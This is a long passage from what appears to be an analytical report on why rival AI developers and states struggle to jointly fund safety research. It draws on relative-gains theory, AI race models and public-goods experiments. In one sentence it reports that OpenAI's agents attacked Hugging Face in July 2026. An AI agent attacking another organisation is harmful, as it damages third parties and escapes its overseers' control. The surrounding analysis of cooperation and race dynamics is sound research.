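For nuclear-armed states, the cost of open war is very high, which by this reasoning should make them more relaxed about each other's gains. But sabotage, theft of secrets and economic pressure are much cheaper, and a lead in AI could help with all of them. Developers can't go to war at all, yet a company can use a competitor's safety research to improve its own product and then take the competitor's customers. (Models of AI races build in the same worry by offering a large prize for finishing first.)

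Grieco called Powell's model constructive but replied that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Some of these may be on his 1988 list, which included gains that give a state influence on other issues, even when war is not expected. For example, a country that depends on a rival's models might have to accept that rival's technical standards or trade terms. Powell responded by discussing what analysts gain from different assumptions about preferences and constraints. He and Snidal both presented their work as part of a theory that draws on realism and neoliberalism.

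The objection is fair, but it extends Powell's method more than it damages it. Lost influence is also a loss that comes later, and a model can include it alongside war. If Grieco meant that states dislike being behind even when it never harms them, he was making a different claim that is harder to test.

### Whether a better split can save the deal

If an actor objects to its share, the others can offer it a larger one. The totals in the table show when this can work. Each actor's payoff counts in full in its own valuation and negatively in every rival's, and those deductions add up to r times the payoff. The sum of everyone's valuations is therefore (1 − r) times the total payoff, whatever the number of actors.

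Suppose a deal raises the total payoff of three developers by $10 million each, or $30 million in all, after they arrange payments among themselves. Each developer values the deal at its own $10 million gain minus r times the others' average gain, also $10 million, so the value is positive whenever r is below 1. In that range, the developers can make any deal that raises the total acceptable to everyone by redistributing costs, as long as they can enforce the deal and pay each other. At r = 1, they can't all prefer a deal to no deal, because the developer that gains least can't gain more than the average of the others. At best, they can split the gains equally, which leaves them all indifferent.

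Rivalry also leaves less to bargain over. With three actors, each needs at least r/(2 + r) of the total gain to prefer the deal to having no programme. At r = 0.5, each needs 20%, which leaves 40% to negotiate over. At r = 0.9, each needs 31%, which leaves 7%. A small disagreement about who benefits most could then prevent a deal that would have helped everyone.

In the three-developer example, a 10-unit programme is still best for the group at r = 0.5, but the small developer must receive about $300,000 to prefer it to no programme at all. If the small developer knows that the large developer will otherwise buy 5 units alone, it will pay up to about $300,000 to join the 10-unit programme. A credible plan to go ahead without a reluctant member can therefore remove the need to pay that member to join.

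*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) explains that two conditions must hold for relative gains to block a deal that would benefit both sides. First, the states must be unable to promise credibly that they won't use their gains to extract more later. In the war example, B would have to be unable to commit to not attacking. Retaliation, the usual remedy for a broken promise, may fail here because the deal has weakened the side that needs to retaliate. Second, the states must be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves their current bargaining power. If A and B could split the same gain of 4 equally, B's odds in a war would presumably stay at 50% and A would have no reason to refuse.

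Fearon complained that proponents of the relative-gains argument had not explained when the second condition would hold. By his account, Grieco replied in 1993 that "In the real world states can and sometimes do receive unequal gains". Grieco also thought it implausible that states would routinely settle such worries by bargaining. Fearon regarded this as mere assertion.

The first part of Grieco's reply doesn't help him much, since a state that accepts an unequal deal evidently finds the inequality tolerable. The second part is more convincing for AI than Fearon's criticism suggests. An equal split in the 10-unit programme would require the other two developers to pay the small one about $2 million, on top of covering the full cost of the research. An American company would find it hard to justify paying a Chinese competitor, and a government would find it harder still. Waiving the small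 developer's fee would be easier to justify, but it wouldn't be enough to equalise the gains.

It is also unclear what counts as an even split. If a company worth $10 billion and a company worth $1 billion each gain $100 million, the gap stays at $9 billion, but the larger company falls from 10 times the value of the smaller one to about 9.2 times. Leaders may prefer to preserve the ratio, while followers prefer equal amounts. The r formula measures only differences, so it doesn't capture this disagreement.

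Fearon also mentioned that states might reject every way of dividing the expected gains if they are very averse to risk and don't know who will gain more. He did not develop the idea, but it fits alignment research well. When researchers developed RLHF as an alignment technique, few people could have said which company would profit most from it. A contract can compensate a member for a rival's known gains, but it is much harder to write one for gains that nobody can foresee.

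### Holding out for better terms

Fearon's main point was that states have to agree on one of many possible deals before they can enforce it. They may all prefer any of these deals to no deal but disagree about which is best. This bargaining problem can arise even when no one cares about being ahead. Two developers with r = 0 could both want a $10 million fund but fail to create it because each insists that the other pay $7 million.

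Neoliberals had argued that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because the threat of future punishment deters cheating. Fearon showed that long horizons also make agreement harder, because the longer a deal will last, the more a better share is worth and the longer each side is willing to wait for it. His main example was the early Cold War arms race. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". On Fearon's reading, both countries paid for years of arms partly because the American side expected to get better terms by waiting.

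He saw the same pattern in border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement should last and the parties may hold out for years. States agree faster on short-lived matters, such as a joint intervention in currency markets. He was cautious about this evidence because these cases differ in many ways besides the length of the agreement. Still, it suggests that a one-year research fund may be easier to agree on than a permanent institution, even for members that would prefer the institution.

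Negotiations among many parties add pressure to settle, because the others may go ahead without a holdout. During talks on the Single European Act, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area between themselves whenever discussions with Britain stalled. Such a threat works only if the others can do without the holdout and exclusion would hurt it. A developer loses nothing by being excluded from a fund that shares its results openly, so the threat could be more effective with a members-only testing service.

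*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* takes the bargaining view further and argues that the choice between absolute and relative gains obscures more than it reveals, because dividing a good is always relative. In its example, China kept what it had in a settlement and India accepted less than it wanted. India lost in relative terms, but an observer can infer little from that about how much India minded China's gain, since India may have had no better terms available.

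### When the shared loss would be catastrophic

The r formula gives an implausible result when a danger threatens everyone equally. An actor with r = 1 would pay nothing to prevent a disaster that destroyed it and all its rivals, because its rank would not change. Few people would say this describes a government or a company. In Waltz's theory, states care about their position because it helps them survive, so they have no reason to sacrifice their survival to protect it. A constant r may describe how states compete over trade or weapons but be badly wrong about how they act when they could all lose everything.

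Rivalry can still block a programme that reduces the risk of catastrophe if the programme also gives a competitor another benefit. Suppose a disaster would cost each of two developers $50 billion, and joint research would cut its probability by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $50 million to each. The research would also bring the second developer $80 million from better products. Ignoring the cost of the research, the first developer refuses if its r is above 0.38. If the research cut the probability by a full percentage point instead, and the second developer still gained $80 million from better products, the first would refuse only if its r were above 0.86.

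A large shared danger therefore makes refusal less likely, but only if the actors believe that the programme substantially reduces it. It is hard to convince them of this for AI catastrophes, while a rival's commercial gain is easier to see. Limiting the programme to what Blomquist and colleagues call separable safety work, such as shutdown mechanisms, helps because it gives a competitor less to build into its products.

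A state that thinks an AI accident would mainly hurt the country where it happened has less reason to make its rival's systems safer. Even if two developers stop caring about who is ahead because they fear the same catastrophe, each still prefers that the other pay for the safety research. A developer might even hold out longer because it believes its frightened competitor will pay first.

### How to recognise a high weight

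A refusal to join is poor evidence of a high r. The United States or China might decline a common safety programme because it expects the other to pay anyway, fears leaks, thinks the other will cheat, or wants better terms. A state with r = 0 could have any of these reasons. On Powell's reading, it could also have Grieco's fear if it expects the other to use its gains in a later conflict.

A stated willingness to slow down if others do, like Anthropic's, is also ambiguous. It could come from a company that doesn't care about its rank and thinks slowing down is safer for everyone, or from one that cares a great deal about its rank and would keep it if every company paused.

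Better evidence would come from an actor that gives something up to keep a benefit from a rival. If one of two rivals sacrifices $1 billion to deny the other $4 billion, and has no other reason to, its r is at least 0.25. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though the scope has changed, at some cost to American chipmakers. This suggests that its r is positive, and possibly substantial. Calculating r would require estimating what the chips were worth to China and how much of the American motive was fear of their military use. On Powell's account, that fear is part of what r measures, but it would justify a high r for chips and a much lower one for, say, a shared format for incident reports.

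Most of the conditions on Grieco's list point to a high weight between the two countries. They are adversaries, AI bears on their security, and each could turn a lead in it into power elsewhere. By the same list, the weight should also have been high between the United States and the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, yet Washington shared basic designs for nuclear safety devices. If fewer accidents benefited both sides equally, an American government with r = 1 would have had no reason to share them. One episode can't establish a general weight, and people remember this one partly because such transfers were rare. But it suggests that r can be well below 1 between bitter rivals when the technology gives the recipient little it could use against the donor.

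If every dollar that one developer gains from shared research costs a rival 20 cents in lost sales, the rival behaves as if its r were 0.2, even if its managers care only about profit. Economists could estimate r from how readily customers switch between the two. It would be higher in a market where the best model takes nearly all the business. It could also differ a great deal between projects, since a better shutdown procedure, unlike a better chatbot, probably doesn't win customers.

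The cleanest test would hold a developer's own benefit fixed and change only its rival's. An organiser could privately ask a company what it would pay for a programme that excluded a named competitor, and then what it would pay if the competitor were included. If the competitor would gain $10 million and the company's offer falls by $3 million, the company puts a weight of 0.3 on its rival's gains. Laboratory tests of rivalry do something similar with small sums. A developer has more reason to misreport than a laboratory subject does, because a company that claims to resent its competitor's gains can ask for a discount.

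## Models of competing AI developers

A developer can use the results of a shared safety programme to make its AI systems safer, or to develop them faster at the same risk as before. If every developer chooses speed, the programme they paid for accelerates the race without reducing risk. Models of AI competition represent this choice as a trade-off between safety and performance.

### The original race model

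Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a successful AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

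A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds. A disaster gives everyone 0. If another team succeeds, the losers each get 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards the winner. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. (Enmity does much the same work as the relative-gains weight.)

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, x, raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times s. But with n teams, each team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and lowering safety makes those wins riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by x/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en.

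The table applies the model's formulas to this case and two others, with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

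Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader then chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up would rather lose than cut corners to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, that level is only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

This is a weak argument for secrecy, because it depends on the model's rule for who wins. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later analysis in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and a team can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners.

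### What developers do with cheaper safety

Armstrong and colleagues did not model shared research, but two simple extensions of their model lead to opposite conclusions about it. When two teams have an enmity of 1 and know nothing about capabilities, each chooses a safety level of 0.5.

If shared research halves the speed a team loses for each unit of safety, it has the same effect as doubling μ. Both teams then choose complete safety, and the risk falls from 50% to zero. Reducing the loss by 20% would lower the risk to 37.5%.

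Suppose instead that the research adds 0.2 to every team's safety, however careless the team is. Each team cuts its own precautions from 0.5 to 0.3, and the risk stays at 50%. The research lowers the risk only if it adds more than 0.5, because the teams then have no precautions left to cut. If it adds 0.6, the risk falls to 40%.

The difference also affects who would pay. The teams gain nothing from the extra 0.2, so neither has a reason to fund it. Halving the cost of safety, however, doubles each team's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5. A developer that expects competition to use up all the benefit of safety research may refuse to contribute even if nobody else will.

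Trager, Bova and colleagues studied the problem with their safety-performance trade-off model, described in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In the model, each company faces a curve showing the best performance it can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough makes a system safer at a given level of performance, but it also lets companies build riskier, more capable systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the entire safety gain. This is called risk compensation. Seatbelts, for example, may encourage faster driving, but they usually still save lives, partly because most drivers aren't racing each other.

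However, companies already at a performance boundary, where going any further is too expensive, have nothing to spend the saving on, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Careless companies are more likely to be at this boundary, so they may benefit from small improvements, whereas moderately careful companies would spend the saving on performance. Only a large improvement is sure to help with moderately careful companies. A breakthrough can even increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation consider this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions.

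The model leaves out safety research that moves the boundary itself, as RLHF probably did.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers buy computing power (compute) and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but can make its system harder to keep safe. The safety formula is

s = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × (performance)^−θ

where s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance. A is the productivity of safety work, α measures how well safety scales with compute, and θ measures how much performance undermines safety. Performance scales with its own share of compute to the power β.

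A common programme would raise A for everyone. Jensen and colleagues did not report the effect of such an increase, but it can be calculated for an example. Suppose two identical developers have α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1, and each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A unit of compute costs a tenth of the prize, and in a disaster a developer loses only its chance at the prize. If A doubles and neither developer changes its spending, each one's risk falls to 5.3%. In equilibrium it falls only to 6.6%, because each developer cuts its safety compute by 29% and raises its performance compute by 17%, and these changes cancel a bit less than a third of the improvement.

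*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) found a similar fraction in a quite different model. Three developers choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research during a "takeoff", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, they spend half of their compute this way and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and that share stayed the same, the risk would fall to 63%. But the developers respond by raising the share to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. For larger improvements in safety research, the extra capability research cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

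These two fractions agree mostly by luck, since different parameters would change both, but they do suggest that complete cancellation is a special case. An organiser can also partly control which case applies. A cheaper way to test models probably lowers the cost of each further precaution, while a ready-made filter that protects even a careless developer is closer to the free 0.2. The organiser could also make members promise to maintain a minimum level of their own precaution, so that they can't cut below it when they receive the filter.

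### Giving developers cheaper compute

A programme might offer its members compute instead of research. In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheaper compute makes identical developers safer if θ is below α/β and less safe if θ is above it. With α = β = 0.5, a developer that quadruples all its compute doubles its odds of avoiding disaster if θ is 0, but halves them if θ is 2. If making capable systems safe is hard enough, a general compute subsidy is therefore a bad safety policy unless recipients have to use the compute for safety.

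Subsidising only one developer can work very well if the subsidy is large enough. Its rivals become practically unable to compete, so it can concentrate on safety. This assumes that performance is valuable only as a way to win. It would also be strange to ask the rivals to fund a subsidy that shuts them out of the competition.

Smaller subsidies often backfire, even when they go to a developer that is somewhat more careful than the others. Helping the more careful developer is reliably better than helping its rival only if the two disagree greatly about how hard safety is and the winner alone can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of parameters, but did not prove them.

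Help can also come with conditions. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. According to Jensen and colleagues, the leader has a reason to offer this deal if the two are not too close in capability. Developers that are nearly level may therefore be unable to make such a deal, and they are the ones Armstrong and colleagues would worry about most.

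### Whether safety progress can slow a race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would hold their models to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them to. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the leading model is ahead of safety, a disaster can end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's (α and β have different meanings in Jensen and colleagues' model).

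The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Below the lower cutoff, the companies can't sustain a safe pace. Between the two, either racing or keeping to the safe pace can be an equilibrium. Above the higher cutoff, racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down briefly even against a rival that never slows down.

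With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant disaster rate of 0.4, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half of top speed, and a safe pace is impossible. At 70% of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and the companies may or may not race. At 90%, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster safety research can make companies more willing to wait for it, because they lose less by waiting when safety is never far behind. This is a more hopeful result than risk compensation. But if the danger grows in proportion to how far the leading model is ahead of safety, a race can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to top speed. Where racing and waiting are both possible outcomes, research alone may not move the companies from racing to waiting, because they also need to expect each other to slow down.

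Fudenberg and Koh represent hidden progress as a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the model. In the intermediate range, a long enough delay can destroy the safe equilibrium, because a company can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. They suggest that placing an outside evaluator in each company could shorten the delay. A common programme could pay for these evaluators, who wouldn't have to reveal to rivals how any model works.

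Gan is less optimistic about safety work without a limit on speed. If every developer has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%, because developers put the rest into capability research. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, the risk falls to 4%. Gan also finds that developers would slow down if they all published their capability findings at once, since nobody could get ahead. The imagined alignment fund publishes only safety findings, so developers would still compete on capabilities.

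### Voluntary commitments with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study a short race in which pairs of developers can promise each other to work safely. Unsafe work is faster and cheaper, but a disaster may wipe out the winnings of a developer that does it. An agreement takes effect only if both sides join, and a developer can follow one of five strategies:

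- Commit, keep the promise, and punish a partner that breaks it.
- Commit and keep the promise, but never punish.
- Commit and break the promise.
- Refuse to commit and work unsafely.
- Refuse to commit and work safely anyway.

When a developer breaks its promise, its partner can punish it by slowing it down, but the partner loses some speed too. In another version of the model, an outside institution imposes the punishment instead. Successful strategies spread because other developers copy them.

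If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, developers as a group do better with safe work once the chance of disaster is above 33%, but left to themselves they tend to work unsafely until it reaches 78%. Han and colleagues report that between these two thresholds, commitments lead to more safety than punishment without commitments. Below 33%, where the group does better by taking risks, punishing all unsafe work can hold back useful innovation. Voluntary commitments avoid this because developers that made no commitment are not punished.

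However, their calculation of what is best for the group counts only the developers. A 20% chance of disaster falls in the range where they recommend leaving risk-takers alone, but the people harmed by a disaster might disagree. The second strategy also has a familiar problem, since it free-rides on the partners that bear the burden of punishing. A common programme that funded an independent enforcer would spread that burden over all its members.

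### Where the numbers come from

Most of the parameters in these models are assumptions. Gan takes his 75% chance of catastrophe from a judgement in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the market's reward for speed so that developers spend half of their compute on capability research. When he lowers the chance of catastrophe to 25%, the share of the extra risk from racing that is explained by competition for first place falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over two ways of calculating it. If the chance is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race, however strongly the market rewards speed. The models are better at showing which circumstances would change a developer's behaviour than at predicting how much risk a particular programme would remove.

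These models also do little to show who would pay for safety work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at a speed set in advance and at no cost to anyone. The same is true in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two identical players racing to artificial general intelligence and leaves investment in safety research to later work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in practice as limited. The record of past commitments is therefore not yet enough to choose confidently between, for example, Han and colleagues' optimism and Gan's view that developers would break a voluntary pledge to slow down.

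### Five factors that favour cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, take a less mathematical approach. They name five conditions that make it easier for competing companies to cooperate on responsible AI development. In 2026, most of these conditions look more favorable for sharing the cost of research than for slowing down.

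In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing frontier development so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Public agreement between rivals is encouraging, but it is easy to give, and the developers still can't see each other's unreleased models. Paying into a fund requires less trust than slowing down because an auditor can confirm a payment.

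Every developer would benefit from a better way to detect deception in a model, but the benefit shrinks if they use the added safety to justify moving faster. Companies that expect to trade nearly all of it for speed have less to gain from cooperating than one would expect from the quality of the research.

A company that pays into a shared fund alone loses only its contribution, while one that slows down alone could lose its place in the market. In the baseline case of Gan's model, if one of the three developers cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, its chance of winning the main prize falls from a third to about 1%. The other two slow down only partly, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

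**Little to gain from exploiting others' cooperation.** A free-rider on a research fund saves its fee, while a company that races as others pause gains a lead. The value of a lead is uncertain. In Gan's model, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, but this figure comes from the assumed speed of the race, not from market data. Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market later often do better, partly because they can use the leader's research.

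In 2019, the idea that developers would all suffer large losses if nobody cooperated was mostly a prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and one company's failure harmed another. But the attack did not hurt all developers equally, whereas a catastrophe does in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's. In September 2026, six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so signing it is weak evidence that the companies fear a shared disaster more than falling behind.

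## Experiments with people who can pay or hold back

The models described so far rely on assumptions about how payers behave. Economists can test some of these assumptions in a laboratory by giving people real money and a reason to let others pay.

### The public goods game

The standard test is the public goods game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used, four people each receive 20 tokens, which they later exchange for cash. Each decides privately how many tokens to put into a common project and keeps the rest. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. A token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it up. One round might go like this:

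| Player | Pays in | Keeps | Gets from the project | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Each player would have ended with 32 tokens if all four had paid in everything, and with 20 if nobody had paid. But D, like every other player, does best by paying nothing, whatever the others do. The incentive to pay is weaker here than in the three-developer example, where the large developer gained enough to buy 6 units by itself. If players care only about their own money, the theory predicts that the project gets nothing.

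Real players start out far more generous than that. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 earlier experiments in which average contributions began at 40% to 60% of what people had. But in the final round, 73% of the 1,042 players paid nothing, and many of the rest paid very little.

Contributions fall over repeated rounds partly because many people are conditional cooperators, who pay if others pay. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to the fact that many of them want to pay a little less than the others. Suppose everyone pays 10 tokens in the first round and then 80% of the previous round's average in each later round. By the tenth round the average is down to 1.3 tokens, although nobody set out to free-ride. A safety fund that publishes what each member paid every year and then asks for new pledges could shrink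 in the same way.

### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter were mainly interested in what happens when players can punish each other. Their 112 students played ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten rounds with a second stage, in which each player saw what the others had contributed and could buy punishment points to reduce the others' earnings. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. The first two points given to a player cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more.

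In the round above, suppose that A, B and C each give D two punishment points. D loses 60% of 40 tokens and ends with 16. The punishers end with 18, 18 and 28. Together the four now have 80 tokens, the same total as if nobody had contributed. Punishment is worth the lost tokens only if it changes what D does later, or if the fear of it stops most people from behaving like D.

Selfish players would never punish in the last round, because it costs money and there is no later round to influence. Knowing this, they would have no reason to punish or contribute in the round before, and so on back to the first. The students behaved quite differently, as their average contributions (out of 20 tokens) show:

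| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same four people throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

When groups stayed together and members could punish each other, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round. Students who had first played without punishment raised their contributions as soon as it became available, before anyone had used it, so the threat alone had some effect. Players whose contributions fell furthest below the others' average received the heaviest punishment.

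A group can contribute more and still end up poorer. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, one of the largest experiments of its kind. They recruited 7,100 people online to play 360 versions of the game, varying 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. Earlier researchers had usually changed only one or two features at a time. Alsobay and colleagues argue that meta-analyses of those studies are limited because the studies differ in too many other ways to compare and journals may have left out disappointing results.

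Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, a much smaller rise than Fehr and Gächter found. There was less room for a rise because people were already contributing far more without punishment. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale from 0, what a group earns if nobody contributes, to 1, what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In a first wave of experiments, punishment lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave, which repeated each of its versions several times, earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, which might just be chance.

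The effect of punishment varied widely around the average. In one version from the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised them from 0.63 to 0.81. Whether players could talk to each other was more than three times as important for predicting the result as any other feature, and talking consistently made punishment work better. Punishment also worked better in longer games, but only if players could talk. How much a punishment took from its target, relative to what it cost the punisher, hardly mattered, though Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model may have missed an effect.

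An organiser drafting a common safety programme for AI developers might spend months negotiating the size of the penalty for non-payment, although regular talks between members probably matter more. But antitrust law makes company lawyers nervous about such talks, and they would be even more nervous about competitors jointly punishing a rival.

### A target and a known risk

In the public goods game each token does the same amount of good, but some dangers can be prevented only if the total effort reaches a certain level. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues designed a game for this case in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six people start with €40 each and have ten rounds to collect €120 between them. In each round a player pays €0, €2 or €4. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what they didn't pay. If it falls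 short, everyone loses all their remaining money with a probability the players know from the start.

An equal share is €20 per player, or €2 a round. The table shows what each player keeps if everyone pays that share, what each can expect to keep if nobody pays, and how many groups succeeded.

| Chance of losing everything | Kept if all pay €20 | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
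|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10% risk acted reasonably, since on average they did better by missing the target. The result at 90% is more troubling, because half the groups failed, most of them narrowly, even though everyone knew that success was worth five times as much as doing nothing.

They failed because each player preferred somebody else to fill the gap. If the other five have paid €100, the sixth should pay the last €20, because keeping €20 for certain is better than a 10% chance of keeping €40. The sixth should also pay if the gap is €30. A player who sees this can hold back early and hope a more anxious player makes up the difference. If several players try it, they run out of rounds. Frightened developers might delay in the same way, as the section on rivalry suggested, even when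 all of them believe the danger is real.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a related game in which players could signal how they felt and what they expected. Groups did better with these signals because cooperative players kept paying when the group fell behind. Committed free-riders ignored the signals. This is a reason for an organiser with limited time to support willing members before trying to persuade free-riders.

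Unequal resources create another difficulty. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version in which the six players started with amounts from €20 to €60 and the target stayed at €120. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports on a similar game with richer and poorer players. In both, the poorer players paid a disproportionate share of the cost, the reverse of Olson and Zeckhauser's exploitation hypothesis. This may be because people treat equal payments as fair, even though paying €20 each takes everything from the poorest player and only a third from the richest. Small developers in a safety fund have finance departments and are less likely to make this mistake, but a flat membership fee would still burden them disproportionately.

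### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew the exact target. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg made some groups unsure how much they would lose if they missed the target, and others unsure what the target was. Uncertainty about the loss did little harm to cooperation, but uncertainty about the target destroyed it.

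An invented example shows why. Five developers each stand to lose $100 million in a disaster, which they can prevent by spending $200 million between them on safety. If the other four pay $40 million each, the fifth can pay $40 million to save $100 million, and does. (If the others pay nothing, the fifth won't pay $200 million alone, so the five still need to trust each other to pay.)

Now suppose the loss could be anything from $50 million to $150 million. Paying $40 million is worthwhile even at the bottom of that range.

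Suppose instead that the loss is known but the amount needed could be anywhere between $100 million and $300 million, with every figure equally likely. Within that range, each extra $1 million lowers the chance of disaster by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth $2.5 million to the five developers together but only $500,000 to the one that pays, so each prefers not to pay. No single payment is decisive any more, and the developers face the ordinary public goods game again. If all five reason like this, they spend nothing and the disaster is certain, even though $60 million from each would have removed the risk.

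The problem disappears if the range is narrow enough. If the developers learn that the amount needed is between $160 million and $240 million, each extra $1 million lowers the risk by 1.25 percentage points and is worth $1.25 million to whoever pays it. Each developer then has a reason to pay its $48 million share of the $240 million, as long as the others do.

Later work supports the main result. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups in experiments coordinate well when they know the threshold, but catastrophe is "all but guaranteed" when they don't. The first finding is more optimistic than Milinski and colleagues' result, in which half the groups failed with a known target. The paper also cites evidence that people contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none, so telling people about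 an uncertain threshold seems better than describing a danger that grows gradually.

AI safety is close to the worst case in these experiments because nobody can say how much spending on alignment research would prevent a catastrophe. The amount presumably also rises as models become more capable, and some researchers doubt that a sharp threshold exists. Developers may therefore underpay even if they agree that an AI disaster would be terrible, and better evidence of its severity might not change that. Research on how much safety is enough could raise contributions more. For example, if a testing body could determine which precautions a given model needs, developers would have a clear target for part of the problem.

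An organiser can also invent a target, such as a minimum budget below which the fund returns everyone's money. This target gives members a number to coordinate on, but reaching it doesn't mean the models are safe.

### Holding back to stay ahead

In all these games, a player who holds back may just want to keep the money. Rivalry is easier to see when contributing is profitable. Suppose each token contributed to the four-player project pays every player 1.2 tokens instead of 0.4. Contributing a token then earns the player a net 0.2, so a player interested only in money contributes all 20. Holding back a token costs the player 0.2 but costs each of the others 1.2, which puts the player one token further ahead of all three. A player whose relative-gains weight, r, is above about 0.17 would prefer to hold back.

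Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, ran some games in which contributing everything was the most profitable choice and others in which free-riding was. Players departed from the most profitable choice at least as much in the first type of game as in the second. Saijo and Nakamura concluded that some players cared first about their rank and only then about their earnings.

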